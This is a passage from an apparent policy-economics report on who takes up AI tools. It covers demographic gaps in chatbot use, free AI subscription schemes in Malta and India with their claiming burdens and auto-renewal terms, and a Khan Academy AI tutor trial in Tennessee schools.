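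The weaker businesses tended to ask about harder problems, though their questions were no fewer or worse. One owner wanted to rescue a shoe shop that was going bankrupt, while owners of successful businesses asked how to expand. Many of the adviser's suggestions cost money to follow, and a failing business can least afford to waste it.

For some owners, ignoring the free adviser was the better choice, although they could not have known it. The trial ran in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so a current adviser might do better. But better advice would not supply the capital that a failing shop needs. Both groups of owners would look equally successful if judged by how often they used the adviser, so usage is a poor way to judge a free AI service.

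### Income, age and education

The Danish and Kenyan studies leave out most of the people a free service might not reach, including pensioners and people in manual jobs. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) covers a broader range of incomes and ages, using home-computer browsing records from more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Richer and younger households took up ChatGPT faster than poorer and older ones, and the gaps widened over the period.

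Browsing records avoid relying on people to report their AI use accurately, but these records do not cover phones. If poorer households rely more on phones, the records exaggerate the income gap. The households had also let a company track all their browsing in return for benefits such as free software, so people who strongly mistrust data collection are probably missing from the data.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) also gives figures for education, from an Italian survey of 1,906 adults conducted between May and August 2025. The table shows the share of each group who had used an AI chatbot in the previous year, calculated from the numbers of users and non-users.

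| Group | Had used an AI chatbot |
|---|---|
| Men | 87% |
| Women | 75% |
| Aged 18–34 | 92% |
| Aged 35–54 | 85% |
| Aged 55–64 | 77% |
| Aged 65 and over | 61% |
| Graduates | 85% |
| Non-graduates | 71% |

The levels are far too high to represent Italy as a whole. People chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media or in newspapers, and 69% of them were graduates. Older Italians who volunteer for an online survey about AI are not typical of their age group, so the real age gap could well be wider.

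The survey is more informative about what people do once they have started using chatbots. Those with some training in AI were more likely than others to use them for learning, creative work and writing, but just as likely to use them for companionship or looking things up. Training may lead people to these uses, or people who already want to write or learn with AI may look for training.

### An assistant built into the task

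*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Argentina with a very different result for education. In late 2025, 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a business problem on a computer. Each read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant on the same screen, with instructions for using it. In this group, 86% of the more educated people used the assistant, as did 81% of the less educated, who had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course.

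The researchers measured performance in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the more educated group | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Both groups did better with the assistant, but the less educated gained more, which closed three quarters of the gap. The small difference in use may explain some of the remaining gap. Suppose people who ignored the assistant gained nothing, but would have gained as much as the others if they had used it. If 86% of the less educated group had used it too, the remaining gap would have been about 0.06. Cruces and colleagues also found that more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed instructions.

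When people were given the assistant and a suitable task, the less educated were nearly as likely to use it as the more educated. The difference was five points, compared with 14 points between graduates and non-graduates in the Italian survey. So less education does not make people unwilling to use AI or unable to benefit from it.

It is much less clear which part of the arrangement achieved this. Participants did not have to find the tool, register for it or think of something to ask. They could also win up to 25,000 pesos, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, for about 20 minutes' work. Everyone had the same office task, whereas in daily life a graduate who writes reports has more occasions to use a chatbot than a cleaner or a driver does. Because the experiment removed both that difference and the effort of getting started, it cannot show how much each contributes to the usual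 education gap. A trial that gave some people the same task and reward, but left them to open a free chatbot in another window, would isolate the effect of building the assistant in.

The participants were also members of online survey panels who had a computer and were no older than 45, which excludes many of the people least likely to use AI. One session could not show whether anyone would use the assistant again the following week. When participants answered further questions without it after the main task, the less educated kept a small part of their gain, but this measures what they had learned, not whether they had formed a habit of using the assistant.

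### Are the gaps closing?

Between men and women, gaps in whether people use AI at all have narrowed, while gaps in regular use have been more stubborn.

| Group and measure | Earlier gap, in percentage points | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Danish workers in the 11 occupations, ever used ChatGPT for work | 16 (late 2023) | 12 (late 2024) |
| British adults, frequent personal use | 4.6 (2023) | 5.7 (2024) |
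| British adults, frequent use at work | 3.5 (2023) | 2.2 (2024) |
| American adults, use chatbots at all | 11 (2024) | 3 (2026) |

The British figures come from Stephany and Duszynski, and the American ones from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. In February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women said they used chatbots, and equal shares used ChatGPT. A slight change to the question since 2024 may account for a little of the improvement. But 27% of men used chatbots every day, compared with 20% of women. Among chatbot users, 54% of men and 43% of women used them daily.

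A worldwide estimate is less encouraging than the American one. In *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, Ethier (2026) describes how Cranney, Delecourt and Koning combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries. In the studies that covered both sexes, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, so men were 22% more likely to use it. The gap narrowed over time but has stayed at about 16% since early 2025. Judging by web traffic, women also spend less time on the most popular AI tools, and the gap is widening for the most advanced ones.

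These findings are compatible. Trying a chatbot once is easy, so the gap between the shares of men and women who have ever tried one will tend to close as more people do. People use a chatbot regularly only if they keep finding tasks for it. An organisation that counts accounts could therefore report no gap while men continue to get more help.

The evidence that gaps in use by income and age are widening ends in 2024, and such gaps often widen early in a technology's spread. Suppose use rises from 5% to 20% among rich households and from 2% to 10% among poor ones. The gap grows from three percentage points to ten, even though the poor households' rate rises from two fifths of the rich households' rate to half of it. The trend by education is even harder to judge, because the Italian survey covers a single point in time and the British figures reported earlier cover only one year.

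### Is AI simply less useful to people who use it less?

If a group has less to gain from AI, its lower use may be a reasoned refusal. Usefulness does affect who uses AI. Blank and colleagues measured the share of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to websites for tasks a chatbot can also do. Households that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. At Middlebury, 87% of natural science students used AI, against 54% of literature students. Usefulness may also explain why education made no difference to AI use within Danish occupations, if education affects use mainly through the jobs people get.

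However, the usefulness of AI in people's jobs poorly explains why women use it less than men at work. Danish women and men expected it to save them the same amount of time, and most of the gap in use remained among colleagues with similar tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers 35 European countries in 2024, found a gap of 4.1 points overall and 7.5 points in the occupations where AI could help most. The gap should be smaller in those occupations if women used AI less because their jobs offered less scope for it.

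In Pew Research Center's survey, 35% of men and 25% of women said that chatbots helped their productivity. These figures include people who never use chatbots and could hardly say that they benefit, so the gap partly reflects the difference in use between men and women. It could also mean that the tools serve women less well.

A tool can also save time without much benefit to its user. In the later Danish study, 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other work tasks, and Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in the first two years. A clerk who knows that ChatGPT would halve the time a report takes may reasonably ignore it if finishing early only means having to write another report. This helps explain why belief in the tool predicted its use so weakly, though it applies to men as much as to women.

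For older and poorer people, nobody has separated usefulness from the other obstacles in this way. A library or charity could start by sitting down with people who do not use its free assistant and trying it on a task they face, such as dealing with a letter from the landlord. If the assistant saves time and they later use it on their own, they probably only needed a first example. If it saves time and they still do not use it, something else is stopping them. If it saves no time, they were right not to use it.

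## Free AI subscriptions in Malta and India

In the Kenyan and Argentine experiments, researchers chose the participants and gave them an AI assistant. Outside experiments, people usually have to claim a free AI service. Residents of Malta can get a paid AI subscription free for a year, but their government requires them to take a short online course first. In India, the mobile operator Airtel and the AI company Perplexity made a similar offer to 360 million customers. Customers could at first claim it with a few taps on a phone, but later they also needed a payment card.

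People can use a chatbot without these offers. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the free plan includes unlimited everyday text chats, and the cheapest paid plan raises the limits on features such as image generation, file uploads and data analysis. In the claiming model, V is therefore only what the paid version adds to the free one, which may be very little for someone who just types questions.

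### A free year after a two-hour course

On 16 May 2026 the Maltese government launched AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for All") for citizens and residents aged 14 and over. People who finish the course get a year of either ChatGPT Plus, one of OpenAI's paid plans, or Microsoft 365 Personal, which combines office programs with the Copilot assistant. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a state agency, runs the scheme, and the University of Malta developed the course with it. The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) and MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* set out what a claimant has to do:

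1. Have an active eID account, the electronic identity that Maltese residents use for public services online.
2. Log in to the course website with it, on a phone, tablet or computer.
3. Complete three modules, in Maltese or English, on the fundamentals of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning. They take about two hours in all and include assessments.
4. Choose one of the two subscriptions and receive an e-mail that grants access.
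5. Activate the subscription, which is free for 12 months from that day.

None of these steps requires a payment card. The holder may not sell the subscription or give it away, and MDIA does not have to pay for a second year.

Two hours is much longer than the 15 minutes most Americans expected to spend on the tax-credit worksheet, but shorter than the old five-hour application for food aid. The burden is greater for people without an eID account, who must set one up before they can start the course.

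### How many Maltese residents claimed

In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered and began the course, and 15,839 of them finished it and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). On 3 November the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament that about 50,000 people had applied and about 32,000 had finished, as reported in Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*.

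Calculating a take-up rate also requires the number of people who could claim. The National Statistics Office's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population at 588,254 at the end of 2025, but its headline figures do not include the number aged 14 or over. That number can be estimated from European figures in MaltaToday's *Malta shows slowest ageing rate in the EU, Eurostat data shows*. In 2025, 69.5% of residents were aged 15 to 64. For every 100 people in that group, there were 26.6 people aged 65 or over and 17.4 under 15, so under-15s made up about 12.1% of the population (0.695 × 17.4%). Roughly 0.7% of residents were 14-year-olds, who can claim, so about 11.4% were too young. The eligible population is then about 521,000.

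| Stage | People | Share of those eligible | Share of those who began or applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began by early July | just over 29,000 | 5.6% | – |
| Finished by early July | 15,839 | 3.0% | 55% |
| Applied by 3 November | about 50,000 | 9.6% | – |
| Finished by 3 November | about 32,000 | 6.1% | 64% |

The take-up rate in early November was therefore about 6%. That is far below the 62% for Pension Credit, but a subscription is worth much less than £2,600 a year. People had also been able to claim it for less than six months, and the offer is still open.

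The 6% is approximate for other reasons too. If only 400,000 of the eligible residents have an active eID account, the rate among people who could start today is 8%. OpenAI (2026) also expects citizens living abroad to take the course, and any who have done so are counted in the 32,000 but not in the 521,000. Some people may also have finished the course without activating their subscription.

The pace has slowed. About 6,000 people finished in the first 48 hours, according to BusinessNow.mt. The average was about 2,260 a week over the first seven weeks and about 930 a week between early July and early November. If the later rate continued, take-up would reach 10% in about April 2027. The first people to finish probably already wanted the subscription, and a summer lull may explain some of the slowdown.

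Of the roughly 489,000 eligible people without a subscription, about 18,000 had applied but not finished. The other 471,000, or 96%, had never applied. Dropouts alone are a poor measure of the course's burden, because many people may have decided not to apply after hearing that the offer involves a two-hour course. They look the same in the figures as people who never heard of the offer.

### Whom the course keeps out

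The claiming model suggests that the course does not deter the people one might expect. Suppose each person considers the time and trouble of taking it equivalent to losing €30, and everyone is 90% sure that the offer is sound and that they qualify.

A translator already pays €200 a year for a similar plan. The free year would save her that money, so her expected gain is €180 and she takes the course. A student who is content with free ChatGPT thinks the paid version would add €20 of value. His expected gain is €18, so he skips the course. A retired carpenter has never used a chatbot and guesses that a subscription would be worth €10 to him. He also skips the course, even if the subscription would be worth €150 to him once he learned to use it for letters and repair manuals.

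The student has reasons for refusing, but the carpenter faces a barrier. He underestimates the service because he has no experience of it. The course could correct his estimate, but he has to complete it first. The translator, who needed no introduction to AI, receives the largest sum. If many of the 32,000 are like her, the scheme has mostly paid for subscriptions that people would have bought anyway.

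Some people want the course itself, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary application form. If the carpenter values the lessons at €25, his net cost of claiming falls to €5, less than his expected gain of €9. Many of the Danish workers also wanted training, but those who had already tried ChatGPT asked for training less often. This suggests that the carpenter might learn more from ten minutes with the chatbot than from two hours of lessons about it.

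### An ordeal, a safeguard or paternalism?

The government backs the course because it considers access to be of little use without understanding. It wants people to use AI "confidently, securely, and responsibly", and Deputy Prime Minister Ian Borg said at the launch that "we do not want anyone to be left behind". The lessons cover how to spot unreliable answers and protect personal data.

Ordeals are usually defended differently, as a way to save money by turning away people who have little need of what is offered. The course might do this too, if the government pays OpenAI and Microsoft for each subscription. If it pays a fixed sum, turning people away saves nothing. Schembri has refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI, saying it contains commercially sensitive information, though he offered to show it in confidence to Darren Carabott, the opposition member who asked for it. Without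 the price, nobody outside the government can work out what each extra user costs or check whether the course saves more than it costs.

The secrecy of the terms may also put people off. Residents who wonder what OpenAI gets in return have no document to check, so a fear that published terms might have settled can still affect their decision to sign up.

The course comes closer to being a safeguard, but it can't protect people who use the free version of ChatGPT without taking it. A 14-year-old who skips the course can still type in a health question, believe a false answer and share private details. The government is withholding only higher limits and extra tools, which aren't the source of most of a beginner's risk.

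The scheme makes more sense if the subscription is seen as a reward for taking the course. Fewer people would probably finish the lessons if the government offered them alone, and 32,000 people in a small country have now had some instruction in checking a chatbot's answers. BusinessNow.mt's reviewer concedes that some of them may have come only for the subscription, but they still had to answer the assessment questions. There is no evidence that people who finish the course go on to use AI more carefully than similar people who did not take it.

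Requiring people to study before they get a free subscription is mildly paternalistic. The offer mostly adds to their choices, since anyone who dislikes the condition can still buy ChatGPT Plus or use the free version. But the money is public, and the government has decided on residents' behalf that they need lessons. A software engineer who already knows the material has to spend two hours on it to get the subscription, because somebody else thinks it is good for her.

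The practical objection to a compulsory course is stronger than the moral one. The course is hardest for people who read slowly, have no eID account, or speak neither Maltese nor English well, and a programme meant to keep people from being left behind should reach them. The group who speak neither language well may be sizeable, since net migration added 13,906 people to Malta's population in 2025, most of them from outside the European Union.

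Malta could keep much of the benefit with less effort from claimants by letting people who pass the assessments skip the lessons, an option its published steps do not include. It could also activate the subscription first and put the lessons inside it, so that the carpenter learns on a task of his own. MDIA could test this second arrangement by randomly assigning some new applicants to it, then comparing how many people in each group still use the assistant three months later and how well they spot a false answer.

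### A free year for Airtel's customers

In July 2025 Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator, offered all its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search tool that answers questions in full sentences. The companies valued the subscription at ₹17,000 (about $200) a year. Customers did not have to take a course or pass a means test. Under Perplexity's terms, they had to open the Airtel Thanks app, log in with their registered phone number, find the offer among the rewards, and create a Perplexity account. The offer closed on 16 January 2026.

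The companies had commercial reasons to give so much away. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian digital-policy publication MediaNama, pointed out in Scroll.in that Perplexity was less well known than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and that many new users would help it raise money. Competitors followed. Reliance Jio, a rival operator, gave its customers 18 months of Google's Gemini Pro, and OpenAI offered everyone in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan.

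In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch published the best available estimates of how many of the 360 million claimed a free subscription. The estimates come from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use.

| Sensor Tower's estimate for Perplexity's app in India | People or downloads | Compared with 360 million Airtel customers |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 56 million | 16% |
| Monthly users at the peak | 22 million | 6.1% |
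| Monthly users in July 2026 | 14 million | 3.9% |

None of these figures is a take-up rate, because they count downloads rather than claims. Anybody in India could download the Perplexity app and use the free version, including customers of other operators. Some people who downloaded it for the offer will have given up before activating Pro. An Airtel customer could also claim Pro in the Airtel app and then use Perplexity only on its website, without a download. The number of claims could therefore be above or below any figure in the table, and only Airtel or Perplexity could supply it.

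The denominator of 360 million is doubtful too. A family may share one phone, one person may have two numbers, and customers who cannot run the Airtel Thanks app had no way to claim. The figure is also a poor estimate of how many people would gain, because someone who already had a free year or more of Gemini or ChatGPT had a good reason to ignore another assistant.

The fall in monthly users is more informative. They dropped by more than a third, from 22 million to 14 million, although Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) describes use as still holding up while downloads plunged. Free years running out can't explain much of the drop, because the first ones ended only during July 2026 and others ran until January 2027. More likely, people tried the app out of curiosity and found no regular use for it, or moved to one of the rival offers. Some may also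 have left because the terms changed.

### A payment card halfway through

Airtel had advertised the year's subscription as free, with no card needed. In December 2025, Perplexity began e-mailing people partway through it, telling them to add "a valid payment method" if they wanted to continue. The e-mail, quoted by Padmanabhan (2026) in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file*, said the subscription would renew automatically at the end of the free period unless the customer cancelled. When asked, Airtel said that its own terms had not changed and that nobody would be charged by default. The two statements contradict each other, and customers could not tell which would apply to their card.

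The change made L, the feared loss in the claiming model, much larger. A student with six months of the free year left might value them at ₹600 and think there is a 10% chance that he will forget to cancel. Padmanabhan gives the price of Pro as $17 a month or $167 a year, about ₹1,500 or ₹15,000. If the student would lose one monthly payment, his expected loss is ₹150 and he should add the card. If the renewal were for a whole year, his expected loss would be ₹1,500 and he should not. His decision depends on the renewal period, which is unclear from the sentence in the e-mail.

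Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Padmanabhan that many Indians are uncomfortable giving card details for a service they might forget to cancel. He also thought the card requirement helped Perplexity by separating casual users from those who may later pay. The requirement is therefore a kind of ordeal, but it selects for willingness to pay rather than need. It also excludes anyone without a card, however much they would benefit from the service.

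Perplexity said the change would "protect the program for legitimate users". Free subscriptions do attract abuse, and Malta's terms forbid people from selling theirs. But Airtel's customers had already logged in with a registered phone number, and Padmanabhan lists verified identities among the things telephone companies bring to such deals. Even if Perplexity needed a card to prove that a customer was genuine, it could have checked the card and let the subscription lapse after a year instead of charging the customer.

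Shiv Putcha, an analyst at GSMA Intelligence, called the episode "just plain wrong". Either the companies had planned from the start to demand a card, in which case the advertising was false, or they changed their minds and owed customers an explanation. He is right that the second case is still a breach of trust, because people had accepted one offer and then faced another after months of getting used to the service. People who turned down the original offer because it looked too good to be true had judged it more accurately than the advertising described it.

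### When doing nothing costs money

OpenAI was more open about the terms of its free year of ChatGPT Go. According to The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025), people in India could claim it from 4 November 2025 by choosing the plan in their ChatGPT account and adding a payment method. BestMediaInfo's *Free ChatGPT Go in India* lists credit cards and UPI, India's system for instant bank payments, as the options. After 12 months, the plan renews at the standard price unless the customer cancels. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) gives that price as ₹399 a month.

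People who do nothing when the free year ends start paying by default, so OpenAI benefits whenever someone forgets to cancel. Suppose 1,000 people reach the end of the year. A hundred of them think the plan is worth ₹399 a month, and the other 900 would rather go back to the free version. If the plan lapsed, OpenAI would collect at most ₹39,900 in the first month. If it renews and one in five of the 900 forget to cancel, another 180 people pay, and OpenAI collects ₹111,720. Nearly two thirds of that money comes from people who preferred the free version.

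Revenue after a free offer is weak evidence that customers liked the service. Begeek reports that Perplexity's revenue in India has risen even as free access ends. People may have found the service worth its price, or they may have forgotten to cancel before their card was charged, and revenue would rise either way. Counting how many of the customers charged had used the service in the previous month would help distinguish the two explanations.

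The cancellation rules make forgetting more likely, because they make it risky to claim the free year and cancel the same day. Under OpenAI's promotion terms, cancelling a free promotion may end access immediately, and signing up again does not restore it. Gizbot told readers that cancelling in the first weeks would end their access on 4 December 2025. Someone who joined on the opening day would then have lost 11 months, worth ₹4,389 at the standard price. The safest time to cancel is just before the renewal date, so customers have to remember for a year and then cancel within a few days. The Week suggested switching off automatic renewal as an alternative to a calendar reminder, but if that counted as cancelling, a reader could have lost the rest of the year.

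Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) reminded readers that the first of these anniversaries fell on 4 November 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that selected customers were offered three months at ₹99 a month after they began to cancel, filled in a survey, and said that the price was a problem and that they would use Gemini instead. Someone who accepts that offer pays ₹297 over three months, instead of the ₹1,197 charged to someone who does nothing. The least attentive customers therefore pay more, though they don't necessarily value the plan most.

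Automatic renewal spares satisfied customers an interruption, but that benefit is small here. Someone who wants the plan after it lapses can resubscribe in minutes and use free ChatGPT in the meantime, whereas someone who doesn't want it and misses the cancellation date loses ₹399 a month until they notice. The plan should therefore lapse by default, because an unwanted lapse does much less harm than an unwanted renewal. Failing that, OpenAI could let people switch off renewal on the first day and keep the rest of their free year.

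Companies can also set defaults in the customer's favour. When the ChatGPT Go offer began, OpenAI automatically postponed the next bill by 12 months for existing subscribers who had joined on its website. Perplexity did much the same for Airtel customers who already paid it directly. But those who paid through Apple or Google had to turn off their renewal first. Under Perplexity's terms, they would otherwise keep paying and not get the free year.

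### Comparing the two countries

| | Malta | Airtel and Perplexity | ChatGPT Go in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Citizens and residents aged 14 and over with an eID account | 360 million Airtel customers | ChatGPT users in India on the free or Go plan, and new users |
| Work needed to claim | Two-hour course | A few steps in an app, later a card | Checkout with a card or UPI |
| Best measure of reach | About 32,000 finished the course (6.1%) | 22 million monthly app users at the peak (6.1% of customers) | No comparable figure |
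| End of the free year | No duty on MDIA to renew | Perplexity: renews unless cancelled. Airtel: no charge by default | Renews at ₹399 a month unless cancelled |

The Maltese and Indian figures are both 6.1% by coincidence, and comparing them doesn't show whether Malta's two-hour course affects take-up. The Maltese figure counts people who had completed a claim on an offer that is still open. The Indian figure, for an offer with no course, counts people who used an app in a single month, some of whom had claimed nothing. The populations and products also differ. To measure the course's effect, Malta would have to drop it for a random group of residents.

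The two offers differ in when they require effort. Malta requires it at the beginning, so a person who keeps putting off chores never gets the subscription. With India's ChatGPT Go offer, most of the effort comes at the end, so the same person gets the subscription and then pays for months they did not want. The Indian design should attract more people, because present bias makes an immediate reward with a distant chore appealing. High sign-up figures therefore deserve suspicion when an offer comes with a renewal date.

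Malta's arrangement is safer for the claimant and the better model for a public service, provided the course becomes optional or much easier to skip. Neither country has tried combining a claim that takes minutes, optional lessons and a subscription that ends automatically.

### Who claimed?

The totals do not show whether either offer reached people who were not already using AI. Schembri's figures for Malta came with no breakdown by age, sex, education or income, and Sensor Tower's estimates do not separate Airtel's claimants from other app users. The Danish, Italian and American evidence suggests that older people and non-graduates, and perhaps women, were underrepresented among the claimants.

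Malta could easily check claims by age and sex, because everyone logs in with an official identity. People aged 65 and over make up about 21% of those eligible, so if they had claimed as often as everybody else, about 6,700 of the 32,000 claimants would be in that age group. Because 53.3% of Malta's residents are male, equal claim rates would mean about 17,000 men and 15,000 women, so a small male majority would not show that women claimed less often. MDIA could publish such counts without identifying anyone.

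Knowing applicants' age and sex would still not distinguish the translator from the carpenter. MDIA would also have to ask them whether they had used a chatbot before and whether they already paid for one. If most had been paying, the scheme has saved money for people who were already convinced. If most had never tried one, even a 6% take-up rate would be a considerable achievement, as long as those people are still using a chatbot when the first free years run out in May 2027.

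## An AI tutor in Tennessee schools

The sign-up figures from Malta and India do not cover what people did with AI once they had it, but schools keep better records of use. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, which includes Chattanooga, students got an AI mathematics tutor without having to claim it, and researchers could count how often the students wrote to it.

### Two years in 18 middle schools

Khan Academy is a nonprofit whose website offers lessons and practice exercises. In 2023 it added Khanmigo, a chatbot that gives hints and questions instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the website and chatbot together in 18 of the county's middle schools over two school years, from 2024 to 2026.

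The students were in grades 6 to 8, roughly ages 11 to 14, and had all fallen behind in mathematics. Their schools already put them in small remedial groups for 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, a lottery picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued with worksheets, small-group teaching and, in 14 of the schools, practice software that had no chatbot. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy with ordinary remedial teaching rather than with no help.

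Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Each term, they gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more than the other students on the district's mathematics test. Over a school year the gain was about 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. It was close to zero in the first year and about 0.08 in the second, though the difference could be due to chance. These estimates measure the effect of being offered the programme, so they include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial groups. By the final term, those students made up about 40% of the sample.

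The evidence for a gain is reasonable but not overwhelming, since the gain was only borderline statistically significant in one of the researchers' checks. Khan Academy also used scores from the same test to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may have matched the test unusually well. Results from Tennessee's own state test, which was not used to choose exercises, are not yet available. But the programme cost only about $15 per student per year. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and intensive versions often cost several thousand dollars per student.

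### How often students wrote to the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to records of their exercises in the second year. Of these students, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message, including clicks on suggested prompts. The table shows how often they did so. A session here runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

| Share with at least one message | Light user (10th percentile) | Median student | Heavy user (90th percentile) |
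|---|---|---|---|
| Days of practice | 9% | 33% | 71% |
| All exercise sessions | 3% | 14% | 40% |
| Sessions with a mistake | 4% | 17% | 50% |

So the median student wrote nothing to the tutor after about five out of six mistakes. When students did write, they seldom asked about the mathematics.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
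| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible, or Khanmigo's question may have called for only a number.

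The school had done all the claiming on the students' behalf, so the whole gap here is between having the tutor and using it.

### Did the tutor cause the gain?

The lottery assigned Khan Academy and Khanmigo as a package, so its results can't separate their effects. Oreopoulos and Low give three reasons to think that most of the effect came from the practice on Khan Academy.

Practice on Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains without an AI tutor. Earlier research on the same website and test, before the chatbot was added, estimated an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, rising to 0.0086 in the classes that used their time best. The Tennessee estimate was 0.0072. If Khanmigo caused the whole increase over the earlier average, it would account for about a third of the Tennessee gain. But close supervision could explain the increase equally well, and the Tennessee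 estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.015.

They also looked at which students improved most. Students who mastered more skills each week gained more, but after adjusting for skills mastered, the researchers found no larger gains among students who chatted more. This comparison could understate Khanmigo's benefit. If the tutor helps students master skills, adjusting for skills mastered removes that benefit from the result. Struggling students may also have chatted more, which would make the tutor look less useful than it was.

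The trial is poor evidence that AI tutors don't work, mainly because so little tutoring took place. Real conversations with Khanmigo may have taught students a lot, but the typical student had few of them. A third group of grade levels with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have isolated the tutor's effect, though with use this low, that effect would probably have been too small to detect.

### Why students did not ask

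A student has to notice their confusion and put it into words before a chatbot can help. In an interview in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Sal Khan imagined sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to come to him for help. "Some will; most won't," he said. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, added that students "aren't great at asking questions well".

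This can't be the whole explanation, because Khanmigo offered ready-made prompts. A student who didn't know what to ask could click on one to get help solving the problem or checking an answer. Most students who had just made a mistake didn't click on those either.

Effort probably matters more. When a student asks for help, Khanmigo responds with another question, which makes the exercise longer and harder. The extra work comes immediately, while the benefit comes weeks later on a test, if at all, so after every wrong answer, present bias discourages the student from asking.

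Students can also get answers elsewhere with less work. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo and gave it up, said her students found it frustrating because it made mistakes and would not give them the answer. As far as she could tell, more of them used AI to find answers than to learn. Older students also seem to prefer a finished solution to a conversation. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2026), 46 German university students chose their own help with a homework problem. In each group, 62% to 71% used only a written worked example, and at most 8% used only its chatbot version.

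A student doesn't need a tutor for every mistake, such as a dropped minus sign they notice at once. The remedial groups in Tennessee had only about four to eight students and an adult in charge, so some students may have asked the adult instead. The logs don't show how often students skipped the AI tutor for these reasons, so they aren't enough to judge how much students should have used it.

### Khan Academy's figures and its redesign

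Khan Academy's own *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo "engage with it", far below 96%. The post doesn't define engaging, so the figure could cover all students who have ever written to Khanmigo or only those who passed some higher threshold, and it may not be the share of regular users. The same post reports 269,000 interactions on an average weekday and more than 108 million since 2023, but these came from a small share of the students with access.

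The two percentages also come from different situations. The students in Tennessee had a scheduled session with the software open, while Khan Academy's figure covers everyone with access, including those whose teachers never mention it.

Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor, Khanmigo. Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that it no longer waits for students to recognise that they need help. It prompts them to explain how they reached an answer, but students can still ignore the prompts. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he accepts that students in the Tennessee trial used the tutor infrequently, and says that all of Khan Academy's school district partners will have the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

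During the trial, on 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the Khanmigo window open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, after mistakes or in general. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and a tutor that asks about a particular answer is harder to ignore than an open window. But the result suggests that having to open the window was not the main obstacle to using the tutor, which still requires students to think.

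Khan also prefers a larger estimate of the gain, 0.14 standard deviations, which he describes as the result for students who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. The researchers did not calculate it that way. Students left the sessions when they improved, so looking only at those who stayed would have removed many of the students who gained most. Instead, they divided the second-year effect on everybody by the share of the year that students in the chosen grades actually spent in the sessions:

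0.084 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.14

The calculation assumes that students kept no benefit from Khan Academy once they had left. If they kept some, the true effect of a full year is smaller than 0.14. The figure also covers the whole package, so it does not isolate Khanmigo's effect.

### Free tutoring that students must seek out

Students neglect optional help from humans too. During the pandemic, the school system Aspire Public Schools gave its students free online tutoring on demand. Robinson, Bisht and Loeb found in *The inequity of opt-in educational resources*, first released in 2022, that only 19% of students ever used it without reminders. According to The Hechinger Report's *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring*, the rate was 12% among students who had failed a class with a D or an F, and students at no risk of failing were twice as likely to use it. Although logging on takes little time, leaving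 it to students meant that those who most needed help were less likely to get it.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 4,763 students. Messaging students alone made no difference, but messaging both students and their parents raised use by 46%. If that increase is measured from the 19%, about 28% of students in those families used the tutoring, or nine more in every hundred. That is a large effect for a message, but most students still never logged on.

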